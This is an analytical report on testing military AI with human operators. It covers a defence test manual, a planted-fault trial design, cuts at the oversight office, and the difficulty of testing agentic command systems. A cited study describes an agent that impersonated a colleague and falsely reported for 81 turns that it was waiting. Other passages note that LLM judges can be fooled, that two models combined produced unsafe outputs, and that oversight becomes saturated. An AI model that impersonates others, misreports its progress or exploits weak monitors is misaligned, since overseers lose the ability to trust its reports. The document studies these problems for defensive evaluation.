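| Whether users can interpret its decisions | Ask why it marked an object, and compare the answer with the machine's log |
| Whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Plant a fault, then record whether and when they respond |
| Operators' cognitive and physiological state | Track gaze and heart activity during a mission |

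Testers must check how well users predict the system's actions, both across its whole performance envelope (the range of conditions in which it should work) and when it leaves that envelope. They should report the two results separately. If operators predict 19 of 20 actions correctly in clear weather but only 8 of 20 in a dust storm, the combined score of 68 per cent hides how poorly they understand the system in the storm, when they most need to understand it.

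Some of the manual's wording is loose. Testers must evaluate "the existence of confidence" between the user and the system, but an operator who is confident in a bad system would meet that description. The manual defines workload as the amount of work the system can handle, rather than the mental strain on its operator. It does require cognitive and physiological assessments, but their stated purpose is "to inform system development", so a worrying result need not count against the system in the final evaluation.

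Every programme's test strategy must also include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. This should force testers to think about operators early, although the manual does not describe what the plan should contain.

### Evidence for conditions that nobody tested

The manual has several requirements that deal with sparse coverage. The first is that testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, in addition to the set the two groups share. The independent set must have no examples in common with the other sets, include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs, and grow over time.

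Testers must also define criteria for an adequate test. The manual suggests two kinds of measure: how much the test data differ from the training data, and how well the combinations of features in the data match those in the operational environment. Suppose four factors, such as weather and the angle of the sun, have four levels each. They form 6 × 16 = 96 pairs of levels. A set of images with 84 of these pairs has a coverage of 88 per cent, but the missing pairs could include dust with a low sun, conditions in which the drone might spend 30 per cent of its flying hours.

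These rules improve the component test, which uses a file of images and no operators. The manual has no similar rule for operators. An operator who took part in earlier trials has already seen the software's usual mistakes, so testers would be wise to keep some operators out of those trials, just as they reserve some data.

The manual requires simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. It favours environments that combine live elements (real people with real equipment), virtual elements (real people with simulated equipment) and constructive elements (simulated people). Testers who validate such an environment must focus on how faithfully it represents the system's performance and the surroundings. This requirement does not mention the realism of simulated people, although the Oxford chatbot trial suggests that they can be the least realistic part.

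Testers must then develop a rationale for the system's performance "across the full space" of operation. This is in effect an assurance case, a written argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is fit for a particular use. The manual does not specify how strong the argument must be. A team that had tested 60 of 15,625 operating conditions could write a rationale for the rest, and a reviewer would have to judge whether to believe it.

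Fielded systems also need monitoring, partly because the rationale may be wrong. The programme must decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Testers must help detect data drift, a change in the inputs a system receives. They must also support ways to switch the system off or return it to an earlier version.

### A test plan for unexpected behaviour

The provision on unexpected behaviour takes up one sentence in the manual. Turning it into a test requires many decisions. Suppose software marks military vehicles in video from a drone, and an operator checks each mark before passing it on. The testers could plant three kinds of fault in a simulator:

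- the software confidently marks a civilian lorry as a military vehicle;
- its marks freeze while the picture keeps moving;
- it stops marking one type of vehicle, as it might if an enemy had found a way to hide them.

They could combine these three faults with light or heavy workload (one video feed or three) and clear or dusty weather, with dust falling outside the expected operating conditions, for a total of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions. Sixty operators, none of whom helped to develop the software, would each work for an hour, with five in each condition. Each would encounter one fault, after the software had worked properly for at least 40 minutes. Every operator would see a different version of the fault, so that the result would not depend on one unusually convincing example.

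An operator succeeds by noticing the fault and responding correctly, both within 20 seconds, before the error reaches anyone else. The testers would also record how long operators took to respond and where they looked, because an operator who never looked at the frozen marks needs a different remedy from one who saw the problem but couldn't find the override.

Operators who reject every mark would also catch the faults, so each session should include some behaviour that is odd but correct. The system passes if the results meet three criteria:

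- at least 54 of the 60 operators succeed;
- at least 16 of the 20 succeed with each kind of fault;
- all the operators together make no more than 30 needless interventions in the 60 hours.

The first criterion protects against approving a system whose operators succeed at most 80 per cent of the time. The table shows how often a group of 60 independent operators would meet it.

| True success rate | Chance that at least 54 of 60 succeed |
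|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 97% |

The second criterion prevents good results with two kinds of fault from hiding bad results with the third. If operators handled one kind of fault only 60 per cent of the time, the system would fail this criterion about 95 per cent of the time.

The plan provides little evidence about any single condition. Even if all five operators succeed in dust with three feeds, the upper bound on the failure rate there is 45 per cent. Operators who meet a fault within an hour are also likely to be more alert than those who have seen none for months. The largest weakness is that testers can plant only faults they have thought of. They can draw on the unexpected behaviour that the manual requires test teams to record, but a new fault may still first appear in use.

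### The decisions left to testers

The manual sets no numerical thresholds for any of its human-machine provisions, so the figures of 80 per cent, 20 seconds and 30 interventions do not come from it. The choice of threshold can decide the result. If the testers wanted the same protection against a true success rate of 90 per cent instead of 80, at least 59 of the 60 operators would have to succeed. A system whose operators truly succeed 95 per cent of the time would then pass the first criterion only 19 per cent of the time.

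The department has good reason not to set one threshold for every system, because a missed error does less harm in a tool that orders spare parts than in one that identifies targets. The manual tells testers to scale their tests to the risk. But the department could still require each programme to write down its own pass marks before testing. Without such a rule, testers under pressure to approve a system could see a result of 50 out of 60 and decide it was good enough.

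A more serious gap is that the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the winner of DARPA's simulated dogfights. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature there. Yet its instructions to testers include planning for hallucinations, a fault mainly of generative AI.

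The department already uses generative AI in combat. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe how US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System platform, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign against Iran.

Much of the manual would still be useful for such a system. The test plan above would need few changes, because testers can plant bad advice from a language model as easily as a bad mark on a video. The rules on data would be harder to apply. A commercial developer may have trained its model on much of the internet, so testers would struggle to show that none of their independent examples was in the training data.

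### Other advice on the same tests

Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. The manual makes the Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for issuing methods and best practices for AI. That office's test frameworks treat human-systems integration, which means fitting equipment to the people who use it, as a separate kind of testing alongside tests of the model, the wider system and operational use. The manual instead lists most of its human-machine items under operational testing. The practical advantage of studying operators separately is that testers can find a confusing display while it is still cheap to change.

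The office's future is less clear. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that its website now lists only two of its leaders. The official in charge said that existing programmes would continue. The manual also refers testers to the department's toolkit for responsible AI. However, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

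In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective*, which addresses several of the manual's gaps. It recommends turning principles that the manual tells testers to evaluate, such as "equitable", into testable performance measures. It also calls for shared, validated simulation tools, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own.

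CNAS would choose which systems need special attention by the characteristics that make them hard to test, rather than by a definition of AI. That approach would probably cover a language model that recommends targets, which the manual excludes because of the technique behind it.

CNAS also wants operators to work with developers from an early stage, but those operators will know the system too well to serve as typical users in the operational test. Its recommendation that developers, testers and operators keep revising their performance measures makes sense during development, but testers should settle the measures and pass marks before the operational test begins.

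### An unchanged manual and a smaller office

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had not amended the manual by July 2026. Its official list, *DoW Issuances*, showed no change number or date for the manual, so the promised update on generative AI had not appeared.

A programme may be able to avoid some of the requirements. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a board that can waive testing rules that are not in statute. Many of the manual's detailed provisions seem to be rules of this kind.

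The office that oversees the tests has changed much more than the manual has. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff, according to DefenseScoop. He said the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year, MeriTalk reported.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report gives the number of authorised civilian posts on three dates and the length of the oversight list for each fiscal year. The last column below shows the ratio of the two, assuming the list did not change between June and January.

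| Date | Civilian posts | Programmes on the list | Programmes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 89 | 265 | 3.0 |
| June 2025 | 30 | 173 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 45 | 173 | 3.8 |

The letter from Senator Warren's office, which also cites GAO, gives the number of posts before the cuts as 126. On either figure, the office has regained some posts but is still far smaller than before. The workload per post would have risen further if the office had not removed about a third of the 265 programmes on its list. Each of the 30 posts would have had almost nine programmes.

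Removal from the list matters because the director has the power to approve exceptions to the manual only for programmes on the list. The manual still applies to other programmes, but a military service could test one of those systems with too few operators without the director's office having to approve the plan. According to the letter, the list in February 2026 also included only 15 of about 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route to the field.

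The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields where they lacked expertise, and that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their warning about risk is a judgement from an office that had lost most of its posts, rather than a count of cases, but they are best placed to know what they no longer have time to check.

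The reorganisation ended staff support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose researchers wrote several of the papers on testing autonomous systems described earlier. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

Outsiders can now learn less about how the tests are going. According to the letter, the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. POGO, a group that monitors the government, has archived copies, but those old reports cannot show whether new AI systems go through the operator tests that the manual requires.

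## AI agents in military command, and tests of a team whose machine part keeps changing

The Pentagon's 2024 manual excludes generative AI, but in June 2026 the department launched a network of AI agents to advise its commanders. An AI agent works toward a goal over many steps and chooses which data to search and which tools to use. It usually consists of a language model and surrounding software, including a memory that carries information from one task to the next. The machine part of the joint system can therefore change even when nobody updates it.

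According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, Agent Network's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, and the department promises to test it rigorously throughout development and fielding. This testing will be difficult. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a defence official from outside the programme calls keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge.

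### Judging the whole sequence

Testers can mark a diagnosis right or wrong by comparing it with the correct answer, but an agent's final answer can be right even if an earlier step was bad. For example, an agent might recommend the right unit for a task after relying on a week-old position report that happened to still be accurate. It might also have cancelled another unit's fuel delivery along the way. Testers therefore need to judge the whole sequence of searches, tool uses and messages, which researchers call a trajectory.

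*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that worked in a simulated company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The researchers examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. The original error came a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. So in about 60 of the 95 runs, somebody reading the record could in principle have spotted the problem in time.

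An AI model located the errors in the runs, so some of the locations may be wrong. The sample also contained only failed runs. It excluded any run in which the agents fully corrected an error, so the study can't show how often agents fail or recover.

### Eight assumptions behind 240 test practices

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 established test practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and examined what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they group into four clusters.

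| Cluster | What established methods assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can define in advance the system's possible behaviour, its inputs, and the tools and data it connects to |
| Stability | Repeated trials come from the same stable process, results stay valid until somebody changes the system, and its goal stays fixed |
| Composability | Parts behave in the whole system much as they did when tested separately |
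| Supervisability | An operator has the understanding, authority and time to stop the system from doing harm |

The researchers illustrate the clusters with imagined command scenarios. In the scenario for specifiability, an agent recommends where to send military units. In one case it recommends moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. In another it recommends moving the unit that protects the main attacking force, one hour before the attack. Testers who group cases by type would count both as reassigning one unit, and might test only the harmless one. They could add the kind of unit and the time until the attack as factors, but the agent can combine units, tasks and timings in ways they haven't listed.

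An agent that maintains a picture of activity at sea for a naval task group has a stability problem. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent passes on sensor observations and its own inferences from earlier observations without distinguishing them. Its growing store of inferences affects what it does next, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has changed the software.

In the composability scenario, a planning agent has three subagents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Testing each subagent alone would miss this. The Air Force tried a real chain of tools from three different companies in a May 2026 wargame, described in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. One tool identified objects, another matched them with available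 forces, and a third generated courses of action.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe alone. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3 per cent of the time using either model alone.

The researchers discuss supervisability using their earlier example of the agent that allocates units. The faster the agent produces recommendations, the more the officer must check, so the officer has the least time for each one when the most is happening. If the officer approves nearly everything, the agent is in effect making the decisions. But a high approval rate alone is ambiguous, because it can result from either a good agent or a tired officer.

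The review is limited because the researchers ran no tests and inferred these problems from the properties of agents and from descriptions of test methods. Classified programmes may also have better methods than the public documents describe.

### Repeated runs, and an agent that remembers

Small error rates add up over a task with many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all 50 steps of a task right about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). For 100 steps, this falls to 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting 50 steps right, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

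Real steps are rarely independent. If half of all 50-step runs were perfect and steps in the other half succeeded 98 per cent of the time, the average would still be 99 per cent per step, but 68 per cent of runs would be free of errors. Agents can also repair their mistakes. With the same average, an agent that fixed four in five of its errors would complete 50 independent steps correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Testers therefore can't work out the reliability of a whole task from the success rate of its steps, and have to run the whole task repeatedly.

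Richard and colleagues recommend repeating a task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. The spread of the results gives the run-to-run variance, which testers need to tell whether a later change in behaviour is real. Suppose a planning agent's completion times have a standard deviation of 8 minutes in the test runs. If times follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation would be 5.5 to 14.6 minutes after ten runs and 6.4 to 10.8 minutes after 30. If an update then made the agent 5 minutes slower on average, 30 runs before and 30 after would detect the change about two times in three.

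Testers also need to repeat each task, not just run many different ones. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time might always complete eight tasks out of ten and always fail the other two, or it might have an 80 per cent chance of success on every task. Running each task once can't distinguish these two agents. Officers could learn to avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it fails, but the second could fail on any task.

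An agent that keeps its memory between test runs may reuse its earlier plan, so the second run isn't a true repeat of the first. Testers can make the runs comparable by wiping the memory each time, but then they are testing a new agent, while commanders may be working with one that has months of memories.

Testers could save copies of the memory at different points in service and start repeated runs from each copy. With five copies, 20 runs from each and a correlation of 0.2 between runs from the same copy, the design effect is 4.8, so the 100 runs give about as much information as 21 independent ones. Twenty copies with five runs each would give about as much as 56.

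Another check described in the review uses a frozen copy of the agent as originally approved. Testers would regularly give this copy a sample of the fielded agent's live inputs and compare how the two agents behave. A gap larger than the usual variation between runs would suggest that memory had changed the agent's behaviour, but not that the change was harmful. For example, an agent that remembers that a bridge has collapsed should behave differently from one that doesn't. Testers could find out which memory caused the change by altering or removing memories one at a time.

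### Why narrow claims are easier to support

An assurance case consists of a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from what testers observed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim in actual use. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part for agents, because the agent in use may differ from the one tested. Testers can therefore complete every required test and still have little reason to believe the results apply.

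Testers might make the broad claim that an agent gives commanders sound advice about where to send units. Even 1,000 good results would support that claim only if the tests represented the missions, enemies and states of memory the agent would encounter. A narrower claim might be that, on missions of up to 12 hours, the agent proposes moving a protecting unit shortly before an attack in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. Three hundred independent simulated runs without such a proposal would give the required upper bound. The testers would still have to argue that the simulated missions resemble real ones, but this would be easier if the agent started every mission with the same memory.

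However, showing that several narrow claims hold doesn't establish a broad one, because their violation rates can add. If 20 such claims each have an upper limit of 1 per cent on violations, as many as 20 per cent of runs could violate at least one.

Richard and colleagues think four kinds of narrow claim can be supported if the methods mature. One is that variance between runs stays within a stated range. Another is that the agent is reliable within a limited mission, much as developers of automated vehicles specify the roads and weather their cars are built for. Limits are harder to set in war because an enemy can deliberately create situations outside them.

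A third kind of claim is that testers can recognise a bad sequence even when its final answer looks acceptable. They can do part of this by applying simple rules, such as checking that the agent consulted a current position report before proposing a move. For open-ended plans, they may use another language model as a judge. The review cites research in which no such judge did well on all types of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90 per cent. The researchers therefore consider these judges better suited to choosing which runs to examine than to certifying a system.

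The remaining kind of claim depends on run-time constraints, which are rules that separate software enforces just before the agent acts. One rule could block any move of a protecting unit until an officer confirms it. This would work even if the agent's reasoning were unpredictable, but only for actions that somebody can define exactly. "Do not weaken the main attack" is too vague to enforce. An agent could also obey the rule about protecting units and still weaken the main attack by sending fuel meant for it elsewhere.

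### Evidence that expires

An agent can change without an update, so Richard and colleagues want test evidence to expire under defined conditions and somebody to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Evidence might expire on a set date, when the agent gains a new tool, or when its behaviour shifts by more than a stated amount. They also discuss reopening the approval of a team of agents whenever its members change.

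Retesting on a fixed date is simple to enforce, but the date may be a poor guide, since an agent could change more in one busy week than in three quiet months. Retesting when the agent's behaviour shifts responds to the change itself, but nobody has established how large a shift should lead to a new test. The researchers call this a primary unresolved issue.

In-service monitoring compares the agent's recent behaviour with a baseline. If the baseline updates to follow recent behaviour, a slow decline can look normal, so testers should keep a fixed baseline as well.

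Even good monitoring takes time to detect a change. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the agent makes 200 recommendations a day, and reviewers check 20 of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, they would have to check roughly 400, which would take 20 days. By then the agent would have made about 80 more wrong recommendations than at the old rate.

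### How well people supervise agents

Richard and colleagues identify human supervision as a strained assumption but do not assess how to test it. They say this would require methods for experiments with people, which their review did not cover. It would also require a measured baseline for the agent, since nobody can judge whether an officer relies on it too much without knowing how well it performs. They call this the largest gap, and it is a serious one for Agent Network because the department's main assurance is that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

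*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster than people can review. The US campaign against Iran gives an idea of the possible pace. Kane and Chaudhry say AI helped to generate roughly 1,000 targets there in 24 hours. One officer checking them all in that time, without a break, would have about 86 seconds for each.

An experiment with programmers shows how supervision can fail even without that pressure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a planted defect that the check missed. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

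Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. The table shows how far they got by the main route. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

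The largest loss came when people checked the code without looking for anything in particular, for example by rerunning the example they had been given. A process measure that recorded only whether they had checked would have made their supervision look excellent. Confidence was no better a guide. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

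Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably separate successes from failures, which is a reason for caution about similar measurements of pilots and military operators. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of that difference may be time spent making the repair.

People fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They may have learned to check better, or become suspicious of the test. As in the tests of doctors, errors were probably unrealistically frequent, so people might be less alert at work. On the other hand, a commander might be more alert, having much more at stake than a volunteer doing a short programming exercise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying heavily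 on artificial checking tasks, a criticism that also applies to this experiment.

Human involvement can still help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work on three systems in which agents that people could steer outperformed fully autonomous ones.

Air Force experiments have involved trained battle managers, but the published results mostly concern speed and the quality of options. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in one experiment 97 per cent of the options produced by the best AI tools were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those devised by people. This compares the best machines with people in general, and does not show whether officers would notice the 3 per cent that were not viable. DefenseScoop reports that an air battle manager in the May wargame told the Air Force his team completed five or six taskings in the time it had previously needed for one.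 This does not show whether the team checked the AI's output, because skipping checks would also save time.

Testers could adapt the planted-fault test, described earlier for drone operators, to command staff. They might give officers an agent's plan in which two parts assume different arrival times, and record how far each officer gets towards fixing the fault, as in the programming experiment.

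An agent's runs vary, so testers would need a way to show every officer the same run. Richard and colleagues describe software that records a run and replays it, which could serve the same purpose as a mimic AI in tests of doctors. But once an officer asks the agent to do something different, the recording no longer matches what the agent would do, so replay is better for testing whether officers notice a fault than how they deal with it.

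### The case against learning in service

A test can't fully reproduce months of real operational memory, so some evidence is available only in service. Richard and colleagues therefore include staged fielding as a possible method. A military might first give an agent to a few users, with limited powers, and extend its use as evidence accumulates. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people must assess agents while they run, because developers cannot list every possible sequence of actions and failure before deployment.

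The objection is that the first users, and everyone affected by their decisions, face untested behaviour. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, soldiers who lose protection because an agent moves it elsewhere have not agreed to that risk. Supervision is a weak safeguard if officers miss quiet faults as often as the programmers did. Monitoring may also detect faults too late, since real commanders would receive the 80 extra wrong recommendations in the earlier example.

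A successful first stage can also mislead. After a hundred independent missions without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3 per cent. The success might also lead officers to check the agent's work less, just when their superiors were giving it more power.

War adds pressure to shorten the stages. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts worked alongside staff at US Transportation Command to build prototypes during the war with Iran. Developers who work this closely with users can quickly learn what is wrong with a tool, but users who need it urgently may come to depend on it before anyone has tested it properly.

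A military could reduce the risk by first running an agent on live data without showing its output to commanders. The agent would build a realistic memory, and testers could compare its recommendations with what the staff decided. This would test only the agent, so officers would then need to work with it in exercises that included planted faults. In the first operational stage, the military could limit the agent to decisions that are easy to reverse, such as moving a maintenance unit between support areas.
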